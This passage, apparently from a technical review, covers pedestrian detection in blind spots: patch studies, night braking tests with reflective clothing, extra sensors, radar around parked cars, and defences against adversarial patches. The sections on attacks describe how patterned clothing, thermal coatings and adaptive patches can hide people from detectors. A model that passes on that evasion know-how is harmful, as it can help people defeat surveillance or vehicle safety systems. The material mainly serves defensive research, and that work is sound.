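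Si, Li and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to detectors in *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance*. Their program places a patch at the centre of every object of one kind, scales it to at most a quarter of the object's box, and adjusts it to lower the detector's training error, which covers both the score and the position of the box. For the physical test, the team filmed a person in four places, recording about 100 frames in each with and without the printed patch, then used software to add frost to the videos. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector found the person with a score above 0.5 and a well-placed box, averaged over the four places.

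| Condition | Faster R-CNN: no patch | Patch | SSD: no patch | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 92% | 93% | 69% | 75% |
| Simulated frost | 57% | 75% | 35% | 56% |

The patch helped most where the detector was struggling, which is encouraging for blind spots. However, the program had optimised this patch on images with the same kind of frost, which real weather would not match so closely. The benefit also varied by place. In frost, Faster R-CNN's share rose from 29 to 63 per cent in one place but only from 25 to 35 per cent in another. Some poses involved partial occlusion, but Si and colleagues don't report results for those separately.

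The pattern helps less when the wearer is far away because it covers fewer pixels, which is also why an adversarial patch becomes less effective with distance. In the earlier example, a person 50 metres away was 34 pixels tall. Their box would be about 14 pixels wide, so a pattern covering a quarter of it would have roughly 120 pixels. In digital tests with frost, the patch raised the share of small objects found from 2.1 to 9.9 per cent. But in a second test with the same detector and type of frost, the share without a patch was already 6.2 per cent, so much of that gain could be noise.

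A pedestrian also can't choose which detector a passing car uses. A patch optimised on one detector improved detection by another only for some kinds of object. A patch optimised by alternating between Faster R-CNN and SSD improved results on three other detectors, including YOLOv5. Si and colleagues say further tests should check whether a patch makes nearby people without one harder to detect.

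### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Ordinary safety clothing is designed to be seen by people, and detectors may respond to it quite differently. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes tests by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in which three small SUVs each drove at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and joints. Strips in those positions help drivers recognise the movement of a walking person.

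The team did 167 runs, with street lighting at 0, 10 or 20 lux and the dummy crossing from either side. The table shows how much speed the Mazda CX-5 lost, on average, before reaching the dummy. A value of 100 per cent would mean that it always stopped in time.

| Clothing | 0 lux | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |
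| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jacket seems to have helped the Mazda on an unlit road and hindered it under the brightest lighting. The Honda CR-V never braked for the jacket or the strips. With low beams on an unlit road, it didn't brake for black clothes either, but under street lighting it slowed down for both black and white clothes. The Subaru Forester stopped in every run except one, in which the dummy wore strips. Overall, the Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of its runs, the Mazda in 88 per cent and the Subaru in 2 per cent.

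Each average in the table comes from roughly four runs, because the team stopped early when a car behaved consistently, so the smaller differences mean little. The effect of the strips is clearer, because two cars did not respond to them at any light level. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars may have registered separate bright fragments instead of a whole person. They also point out that road workers wear their strips on fluorescent material, which might keep the human outline intact.

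The motoring organisation AAA (2025) drove four newer cars at 40 km/h towards a crossing dummy dressed in either ordinary clothes or high-visibility clothing of the class that roadside crews wear. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the effect of the high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Fluorescent material therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem. According to the same article, the cars avoided 60 per cent of night-time collisions, compared with none in AAA's 2019 test.

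The clothing is still worth wearing because it helps human drivers, who drive most approaching cars. The better remedy is to change the detectors. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations vary the dummy's clothes, since a standard dummy may encourage carmakers to build systems that recognise little else. In the IIHS press release *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president also calls on some carmakers to adjust their braking systems.

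### What another sensor adds

When a van hides someone completely, neither clothing nor a better detector helps. The benefit of adding another sensor depends on why the original camera fails. The table is for a setup in which the thermal camera, lidar and radar are next to the original camera and the second camera is somewhere else.

| Addition | Far away | In the dark | Partly hidden | Completely hidden |
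|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second camera | Yes, if it is closer | Only with lighting | Yes, with a clear view | Yes, with a clear view |
| Thermal camera | Only with enough resolution | Yes | The visible part may stand out | No |
| Lidar | Until too few beams hit the person | Yes | Only the visible part | No |
| Radar | Yes, but with little detail | Yes | Often | Sometimes, through reflections |

Adding a second camera is the most direct way to deal with occlusion. Suppose the first camera misses 27 per cent of the people behind a row of parked cars, and a camera across the street with a clear view of the same people misses 3 per cent. If the misses are independent, fewer than 1 per cent of those people go undetected by both. But darkness or fog would affect both cameras at once, so the real figure would be higher in those conditions. A system that responds to either camera also produces the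 false alarms of both.

A second camera view also makes L-PET harder to use. The walker now has to consider the higher of two scores at each point on the ground, so the best route's peak score can't be lower than with one camera. It will usually be higher, unless the two cameras are weak in the same places.

Thermal cameras record the heat that people give off, so they don't need street lighting. Lidar measures the distance to surfaces by timing the return of laser pulses. Li and colleagues conclude in their review of sensors for junctions that no single type meets every need. Ordinary cameras show what an object is but struggle in poor light and bad weather. Thermal cameras work at night but don't track movement accurately, and radar copes with bad weather but is too coarse to trace a pedestrian in detail. They favour lidar as the main sensor because it measures shape and position precisely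 in any light, although it is expensive and returns few points from a pedestrian.

A depth map calculated from the camera's own image can't replace an extra sensor, because it contains no new measurement. In *Occlusion for Free*, feeding such a map into YOLOv8x lowered average precision on KITTI by 2.3 points. The map is also slow to calculate. On a laptop without a graphics processor, a depth program took about 6.2 seconds per frame at its default size, while a small detector took 0.08 seconds.

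### Finding a pedestrian behind parked cars by radar

Radar can sometimes detect a person outside its line of sight, because its waves bounce off cars and walls. *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses this to find people about to step out from between two parked cars. A radar wave hits the rear of the farther car, bounces into the gap, reaches the pedestrian and returns the same way. The radar measures only the direction the wave returns from and the total length of its path, so the pedestrian appears to be straight along that direction, inside or beyond that car.

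The program corrects this in four steps:

1. Find the parked cars in the camera image and estimate their distance with a depth program.
2. Shift the outline of each car until it fits the radar points from stationary surfaces.
3. Trace a line from the radar to each moving point. If the line hits a car, mirror the point in that surface.
4. Discard isolated points, points too close to a car, and groups that show no reflected path.

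Suppose the rear of the parked car is 8 metres ahead, and a moving point appears 9.5 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. Mirroring moves the point to 6.5 metres ahead, still 3 metres to the right, in the gap where the person is standing. Any error in the car's position is doubled in the pedestrian's position, so the second step is important.

Waves also bend slightly around edges, which is called diffraction. It carries some signal into hidden areas too, but the program only traces reflections.

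The team tested three situations at a purpose-built site:

| Situation | Found before any part was visible | Found before the whole body was visible |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian steps out | 1.4 s | 1.9 s |
| Two step out, first one | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Two step out, second one | 0.7 s | 1.0 s |
| One steps out while another walks in plain view | 1.0 s | 1.4 s |

The first column is the fairer measure, because a camera can often detect someone before the whole body appears. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 to 19 metres in those 0.5 to 1.4 seconds and needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop. The longest warning would therefore cover the whole braking distance, and the shortest about half of it. Kim and colleagues also report that the radar first detected people 6 to 7 metres away. This appears to be the sideways distance from the car, so it doesn't show how far ahead the system would work at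 speed.

The reported accuracy of 81 to 90 per cent is the share of frames with a roughly correct position, counted from the first correct detection onwards, so a late first detection doesn't lower it. A position counts as correct if the predicted and true squares, each 1.7 metres wide, overlap with an IoU of at least 0.2, which allows an error of about 1.1 metres. The average error in the correct frames was 0.31 to 0.58 metres.

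Accuracy was lowest when a second pedestrian was in plain view. Their body blocked some of the reflected signal and created extra reflections that looked like people who weren't there. Kim and colleagues expect the camera could help filter these out. They don't report how often the system raises an alarm when nobody is between the cars. On a street with hundreds of gaps, frequent false alarms could lead a driver to switch it off.

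A city could add a reflector at a fixed site. Yasmeen, Kundu and Ram (2026) note in *Around-the-corner Radar Sensing Using Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface* that signals bounced off walls are usually weak. They installed a panel that directs the radar beam into the hidden area, and could then detect the motion of people walking there. The panel needs a known corner, so it suits a junction better than a changing row of parked cars.

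### Following someone through a gap

A camera that has already seen the person may not need another sensor. While the detector finds nobody, a tracker can keep predicting the person's position from their last speed and direction. If a detection box later appears close to the predicted position, the tracker treats it as the same person.

Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second behind a van 5 metres long is out of sight for about 3.6 seconds, or 107 frames of video at 30 frames per second. The tracker by Zhang and colleagues drops a lost person after 30 frames, so it would identify them as a new person when they emerge. It would usually keep track of someone who walks behind a pole or a passer-by, because these rarely hide anyone for a full second.

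Keeping lost tracks for 120 frames would cover the time a person is hidden behind the van, but it would cause more mix-ups. If the estimated walking speed is wrong by 0.3 metres per second, the predicted position is more than a metre off by the time the person reappears, and on a busy pavement someone else may be closer to it. The prediction fails altogether if the person stops behind the van or turns back. A tracker also can't help with someone who hasn't been detected before, such as a child who gets out of a parked car and steps straight into the road. The radar system could start a track in that case, because it doesn't need an earlier sighting.

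Tracking is more reliable when it doesn't have to happen in real time. Software that analyses a recording can use the frames before and after the gap to fill in the path between them. The system that Li and colleagues built to study near misses at the New York junction refines the paths after tracking, and people then check them in several rounds. This works for a safety study but is too slow to trigger an alarm or a brake.

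### Attacks on extra sensors

Attackers can also target any added sensor. Researchers have fooled thermal detectors with small bulbs arranged on a board and with clothing lined with aerogel, an insulating material. A detector that combines a thermal camera with an ordinary one is harder to fool, because it can still find the person in one image when an attack spoils the other. In an earlier attack on such a detector, the person wore a printed patch next to a second one made of aluminium, steel and sandpaper, which doubled the size and was awkward to wear.

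In *Multispectral Invisible Coating*, Kim, Yu and Ro (2023) combined a visible pattern and a thermal one by sticking transparent window film over a print. The film lets about 70 per cent of visible light through, so an ordinary camera still records the print. At a given temperature, the heat a surface radiates is proportional to its emissivity. One of the films has an emissivity of only 0.06, so it radiates a fifteenth as much heat as fabric with an emissivity of 0.9, and looks much cooler to a thermal camera in most surroundings. A second film, with an emissivity of 0.4, gives an intermediate level. Together with bare fabric, the films form a thermal pattern in three shades.

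A program optimises both patterns together to lower the detector's early scores for possible objects in each image, as well as the final score that combines them. Kim, Yu and Ro report that a suit made this way hid its wearer from a leading combined detector in digital and physical tests. However, they had access to the detector's inner workings, which an intruder usually wouldn't have. The researchers also consider large figures necessary for evaluating patches, so most people in their surveillance images are more than 100 pixels tall. The results are therefore a warning about people near the camera, but provide little evidence about distant ones.

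How a system combines its sensors matters as much as how many it has. Suppose a camera misses 20 per cent of people and a radar misses 30 per cent, independently of each other. A system that responds when either sensor detects someone misses 6 per cent of people, but one that requires both to detect the person misses 44 per cent. An attacker has to defeat both sensors under the first rule but only one under the second. A carmaker might still prefer the second rule because it causes fewer needless stops.

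The IIHS test shows that having radar doesn't ensure that a car will respond. Two of the three cars tested had radar as well as a camera, and two failed to respond to the reflective strips, so at least one car with radar failed. Kidd and Spivey don't know why, but this would happen if the software required the camera to recognise a person before the car responded.

Dirt can do similar damage without an attacker. Li and colleagues removed laser beams from two sets of lidar recordings and ran six detection methods on what remained. Detection of pedestrians and cyclists held up fairly well until about 20 per cent of the beams were gone (about 13 on a 64-beam sensor) and then fell quickly, while detection of cars stayed relatively stable.

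Losing neighbouring beams was worse than losing the same number spread across the sensor. If the beams are 0.4° apart, about 12 of them hit a person 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres, but only five hit the same person at 50 metres. A strip of mud that blocks five neighbouring beams could hide the distant person completely, although it removes only 8 per cent of a 64-beam sensor's beams. Spread out evenly, the same loss would usually remove at most one of the beams that hit that person. Beams at torso height mattered most, so Li and colleagues advise operators to clean that part of the sensor first. They also recommend maintenance once 20 per cent of the beams are lost. Operators of a roadside lidar can spot lost beams early, because the same walls and kerbs should return the same beams every day.

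## Which defences stop adversarial patches, and do they hold in blind spots?

Four kinds of defence are meant to stop adversarial patches, which Shams and colleagues did not design L-BAT to do. Developers can train the detector on attacked images, find and remove the patch, add a protective border to the image, or run the detector on masked copies of the image, which can give a mathematical guarantee. Training on attacked images has the best results against an attacker who knows the defence. In one test on photographs of people, it raised average precision under attack from 37 to 78. Most of the evidence comes from images in which people are large and fully visible. Removal and masking probably work worse on people who are far away or partly hidden, because little of the person is left once the patch is gone.

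### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training images but keeps the correct labels, so the detector learns to find people despite the attack. The first studies to do this with patches trained classifiers on pictures that typically had one main object. A street scene may contain dozens of people, and searching for the most harmful patch position on each of them takes too long. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, avoid the search as follows:

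1. For each labelled object in a training image, decide at random, with a 50 per cent chance, whether to attack it.
2. If so, place a square at a random position in the object's box and divide it into 64 small squares.
3. Calculate how strongly each small square affects the detector's error, and keep the 32 with the largest effect.
4. Change the pixels in those 32 squares to increase the error, by up to a quarter of the brightness range.
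5. Add noise to the whole image that also increases the error but is too faint for people to notice.
6. Adjust the detector to reduce its error on the attacked image, then repeat.

The team trained Faster R-CNN on COCO and tested it on the INRIA photographs with patches made using Thys and colleagues' method. The attack was adaptive, because the team optimised the patches on the defended detector itself. Under attack, the defended detector's average precision was 77.6, compared with 37.3 for an ordinary Faster R-CNN. Without an attack, the defence lowered average precision slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, but the finished detector has no extra parts to slow it down.

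Most of the gain depends on the faint noise. Training with patches alone gave an average precision of 35.4, slightly worse than no defence. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8, and choosing the most harmful small squares raised it to 77.6.

The benefit also depends on the detector. Under the same kind of attack, average precision rose from 2.4 to 56.3 for DN-DETR but only from 53.9 to 58.0 for FCOS. Li and colleagues did not train any YOLO detector, because their method starts from a network already hardened against attacks, and none was available for YOLO. Many cameras may therefore be unable to use this defence yet.

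One of their tests suggests that training with patches may work less well for partly hidden people. In a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, the standard training square covers 20 per cent of the area. A square covering 45 per cent worked about as well, but one covering 80 per cent lowered average precision under attack from 78.3 to 63.4. The team suspects that such a large patch destroys too much information. If a parked car hides the lower 60 per cent of someone's body, even the standard square covers half of what remains, which may leave the detector too little to learn from, though the team did not test this.

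### Finding the patch and blanking it out

A removal defence runs before the detector and leaves the detector unchanged. Segment and Complete (SAC), from 2022, uses a network trained on examples of patches to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. It then completes the marked shape and blanks it out. PAD, from 2024, instead looks for areas whose content doesn't fit their surroundings and outlines them with a large general-purpose segmentation model.

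Blanking out a patch can help because a plain obstacle disrupts detection less than an optimised pattern of the same size. In tests for unstaffed shops, *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) found that YOLOv5 performed well when random noise covered part of an object, but not when an adversarial patch did.

Zheng and colleagues compared removal defences on INRIA and COCO photographs, using patches optimised on each undefended detector. The table gives average precision for people, averaged over many patches, and includes two more defences from 2024. NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches. NutNet learns what ordinary images look like and removes areas that differ from them.

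| Defence | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 | SSD | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 46.0 | 16.6 | – |
| SAC | 65.8 | 64.9 | 46.8 | 0.04 s |
| PAD | 80.1 | 82.3 | 69.2 | 32.1 s |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 83.9 | 65.5 | 0.46 s |
| NutNet | 84.0 | 80.9 | 69.2 | 0.07 s |

PAD is too slow for live use. It would take 64 hours to process the 7,200 frames sampled from a four-hour recording. NutNet is about as accurate and more than 400 times faster.

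Defences that learn from examples can fail on an unfamiliar patch, but training on a wider range of patches can help a lot. Against the pattern from *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, average precision with SAC was only 4.2. It rose to 71.3 after Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their collection of 94 types of patch, which did not include that pattern. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still describes the lack of patch collections as a serious limit on this kind of defence.

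Patches that look like ordinary pictures are harder for defences to find. One such patch lowered average precision to 73.5, and applying SAC did not raise it. These patches also do less damage even without a defence, so an attacker has to choose between a strong pattern and an inconspicuous one.

### If little of the person is visible

Removing a patch doesn't restore the part of the person underneath. Suppose a person's bounding box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and a patch 50 pixels square covers the chest. The table gives how much of the box still shows the person after removal. The wide mask extends 10 pixels past the patch on every side.

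| Situation | Exact mask | Wide mask |
|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 88% | 76% |
| Car hides the lower 60% | 28% | 16% |

The person behind the car is already more than half hidden, and even an exact mask leaves only 28 per cent of them visible, so the detector may miss them with or without the defence. The extra 10 pixels remove almost half of what is left, though they hardly matter for someone in full view.

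Removing patches can also hide someone who isn't wearing one. In the physical tests by Zheng and colleagues, PAD found and removed the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches, and it fell behind many other defences. A head above a car roof could be especially easy to mistake for a patch, since it is small and looks nothing like the metal around it. This is a guess, because they don't report results by occlusion.

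Natural obstacles can cause a similar error, because the program may classify a shop sign or a patterned umbrella in front of someone as a patch. Blanking out only the obstacle does little harm, since it was already hiding that part of the person. The mask does more harm when it also covers visible parts, such as the head above the umbrella.

A distant patch can also be too small for a defence to recognise. The defences in the comparison found large patches more reliably than small ones, but recovered fewer of the people wearing large patches, probably because these cover more of the body. The images were only 416 pixels wide. Shrinking a 1,920-pixel-wide frame to that width would leave a person 50 metres away about 7 pixels tall and a 40 cm patch less than 2 pixels wide. No removal program could recognise a pattern that small, though the pattern would probably have lost most of its effect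 too.

### A border that restores scores

The operator can also add a pattern of their own. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*, put a border 80 pixels wide around every image before the detector processes it. They optimise the border in competition with a patch:

1. Start with a border and a patch of random noise.
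2. Paste the patch onto people in a set of photographs, add the border, and adjust the patch to lower the detector's scores.
3. Adjust the border until the detector's output on these photographs is close to its output on the originals.
4. Repeat with new photographs, then keep the border and discard the patch.

The detector doesn't change, and the same border is used for every image. Optimising the border took about five hours on one graphics card. Adding it increased Faster R-CNN's processing time from 70 to 83 milliseconds per image. The table gives average precision on INRIA with patches made by the method of Thys and colleagues. The adaptive attack optimises new patches on images that already have the border.

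| Detector | No attack: no border | Border | Attack: no border | Border | Border, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 89.3 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 69.3 | 59.4 |
| YOLOv2 | 89.6 | 88.9 | 18.8 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

The border can also be combined with training. Under an adaptive attack, a Faster R-CNN trained on patched images reached 54.2 without the border and 63.5 with it.

But anything that raises scores across an image may also raise the scores of false boxes. Suppose a border adds 1 to the unbounded number that the detector converts into each score. A person wearing a patch goes from 0.40 to 0.64, and a poster goes from 0.35 to 0.59, so both now pass a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold would also have let both through. The border of Yu and colleagues should be more selective, because step 3 penalises any departure from the original output, including new false boxes.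 But they say it works by increasing the detector's scores for possible people.

Yu and colleagues measure false boxes only through average precision, which can hide an increase in them. Suppose a detector finds ten people with scores above 0.6, and the border then lifts 20 background boxes to 0.55. Average precision doesn't change, because the false boxes still rank below all the correct ones, but an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would go off 20 more times. They argue that missing a person is worse than several false detections, which is reasonable for a car but less so for a guard who has to check every alarm. Their own test images, taken from video, include only frames with people in them, so those images don't show how often the border would cause an alarm on an empty street.

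The same measurement problem affects the other defences. Li and colleagues report average precision without an attack, and Zheng and colleagues also use it as their main measure. Counting false boxes per image at the threshold the operator uses would better measure the defences' side effects.

In blind spots, the border also takes about a fifth off the height of people who are already hard to detect because of their size. If the original image is 640 pixels wide, the border makes it 800 pixels wide. When the software shrinks both versions to 416 pixels, a person who was 50 pixels tall in the original is 33 pixels tall without the border and only 26 with it.

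### When the attacker knows the defence

Li and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on many of these defences, using the same detector, Faster R-CNN. The table gives average precision. "Patterned clothes" refers to clothing designed by Hu, Huang and colleagues, which Li's team rendered on a computer-generated person. Jedi, from 2023, looks for patches in areas with an unusual amount of detail. The "noise only" detector was trained on images with faint noise but no patches.

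| Defence | No attack | Printed patch | Patterned clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 |
| Border | 69.1 | 19.3 | 2.2 |
| Training, noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 |
| Training, PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 |

NAPGuard adds only 10 points here, but it added 39 for Faster R-CNN in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues. The two studies use different patches and settings, but a gap this large suggests that much of NAPGuard's protection depends on the attacker not knowing about it.

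The detector did worse under attack with the border than with no defence. This contradicts the adaptive test by Yu and colleagues, in which the border still helped. However, the border also lowered average precision from 96.2 to 69.1 when there was no attack, compared with a loss of 0.3 points in the original paper. The border may not have suited this version of Faster R-CNN, in which case the result partly shows the risk of moving a border from one detector to another.

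Only adversarial training gave much protection against patterned clothes. Programs that remove patches don't work well when the pattern covers most of the body, because they remove the person along with it. The detector trained with PBCAT still reached 60.2. Li and colleagues also tested it on four videos of people in patterned clothing, indoors and outdoors, and report, without giving a count, that it found the wearers in most frames.

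They didn't test PAD, which stood up well to an adaptive attack by Zheng and colleagues, whereas SAC did not. Zheng's team attributes PAD's resilience to its complicated segmentation model, which makes it hard to calculate how each pixel of the patch should change. But an attacker can often replace a step that is hard to calculate with a simpler approximation and optimise the patch on that instead, so PAD may not withstand a better attack.

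### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Certified defences aim to prove that no patch of a given size can hide a particular object. DetectorGuard, from 2021, was the first for object detectors. It uses a separate program, which a small patch can't easily mislead, to estimate where objects are, and raises an alert if the detector's boxes don't account for one of them. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), DetectorGuard reduces normal performance by less than 1 per cent.

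*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) reports that its guarantee covers only about 30 per cent of objects in the VOC photographs and 10 per cent in COCO. Those figures are for a single patch that covers 1 per cent of the image and lies far from the object, so they don't apply to a patch on someone's chest. They also include every kind of object, not only people.

ObjectSeeker, their replacement, doesn't need to find the patch. It works like this:

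1. Draw evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, blank out everything on one side and run the detector on the rest, then do the same for the other side.
3. Run the detector on the original image as well.
4. Discard a box from a masked image if most of its area lies inside a box from the original image.
5. Merge the remaining boxes that overlap heavily, and add them to the boxes from the original image.

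If a patch hides a pedestrian, some of the masks cover the whole patch but leave part of the pedestrian visible. An ordinary detector can then find that part without interference from the patch.

To certify a person in a labelled test image, the program checks every position where the patch could be. For each one, it needs a mask that covers the whole patch and a box on the masked image that satisfies

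(τ*A* − *B*) / *P* > *T*,

where *A* is the area of that box, *B* is the part of it outside the person's true box, *P* is the area of the true box, and τ is the share of overlap at which step 4 discards a box. If the check succeeds everywhere, the output will always include a box that covers more than a share *T* of the person's true box, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

The guarantee has several limits:

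- It applies to one patch of a stated size, for example a square that covers 2 per cent of the image and can be anywhere on the person.
- The box may cover only part of the person, or extend far beyond them. That is enough for an alarm but not for a car that needs an accurate position.
- It doesn't limit false alarms.
- It applies to people in labelled test images. An operator can't tell whether the next pedestrian to walk past would pass the check.

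Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker certifies 10 to 40 percentage points more objects than DetectorGuard, depending on the images and the patch, with a loss of about 1 per cent in normal performance. These figures don't separate distant or partly hidden people from the rest, but the formula shows why such people are harder to certify.

The person is again in a 100 by 200 pixel box, with a patch between 30 and 80 pixels from the top, and τ is 0.6. If the person is fully visible, a mask that covers everything down to row 90 leaves a box of 11,000 pixels around the hips and legs. The left side of the formula is then 0.6 × 11,000 / 20,000, or 0.33. If a car hides everything below row 80, the best remaining part is the head, perhaps 30 pixels square, and the left side is 0.03. Even that requires the detector to recognise a person from the head alone.

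ObjectSeeker can't certify very distant people who fall between its lines, because every mask then either covers the whole person or leaves both the person and the patch in view. With 30 lines in each direction on a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the vertical lines are about 62 pixels apart and the horizontal ones about 35. Someone 100 metres away is about 17 pixels tall and 7 wide, so nearly half the time no line crosses them. More lines would help but would take longer. With 30 each way, ObjectSeeker already runs the detector 121 times per image, which takes 8.5 seconds at the 70 milliseconds per run that Yu and colleagues measured for Faster R-CNN on an older graphics card.

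Stating patch size as a share of the image also makes little sense for distant people. In the same frame, a square that covers 2 per cent of the image is about 204 pixels wide, while a 40 cm patch is only 8 pixels wide at 50 metres. The larger square would completely hide a person at that distance from any detector. A useful guarantee for street cameras would be based on the size of the patch relative to the person.

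Newer work on guarantees doesn't yet solve these problems. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guarantees a warning when a patch changes the label a model gives to an image. Earlier methods couldn't give this guarantee for images whose masked copies received different labels. The new method can for some of them, which could matter for a partly hidden person, since a mask over the head may well change the result. But it works on labels and would need to be adapted to bounding boxes before it could protect pedestrians.

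### Several wearers and moving patterns

Attackers may work together, so an image can contain several patches. Zheng and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN against the T-SEA attack with one, two and three patches per image. The table gives the average precision for detecting people.

| Defence | One patch | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 41.0 | 36.5 |
| SAC | 67.4 | 65.6 | 61.4 |
| PAD | 84.7 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
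| NutNet | 86.1 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| DetectorGuard | 70.6 | 70.0 | – |
| ObjectSeeker | 71.5 | 71.0 | – |

Extra patches barely weakened any of the defences. The two certified defences scored lower than PAD and NutNet because they give up some performance in exchange for a guarantee, which this attack doesn't test. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches it has to allow for, because it must try combinations of masks.

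These were still images with patches pasted in by software. Yu and colleagues show a few pictures in which the border restores detection of several patch wearers at once, but give no separate figures for these cases. The clothing videos that Li and colleagues used come closest to a test of a moving pattern. None of these studies measures how long a defended detector fails to detect someone walking through a scene, or tests whether two people can defeat it by coordinating their movements. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that a moving pair could stop a simulated car when a single pedestrian could not, so results for one stationary wearer may not apply to people moving together.

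Movement could also help the defender, because a patch that works from one angle may fail from another. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) uses this by letting the system gather more views of an object. Its tests include patches optimised over many viewpoints and an attack on the defence's own internal calculations, but the detection tests used vehicles, not people. A car gets new views of a pedestrian as it drives, whereas a fixed street camera has to wait for the pedestrian to move or rely on a second camera.
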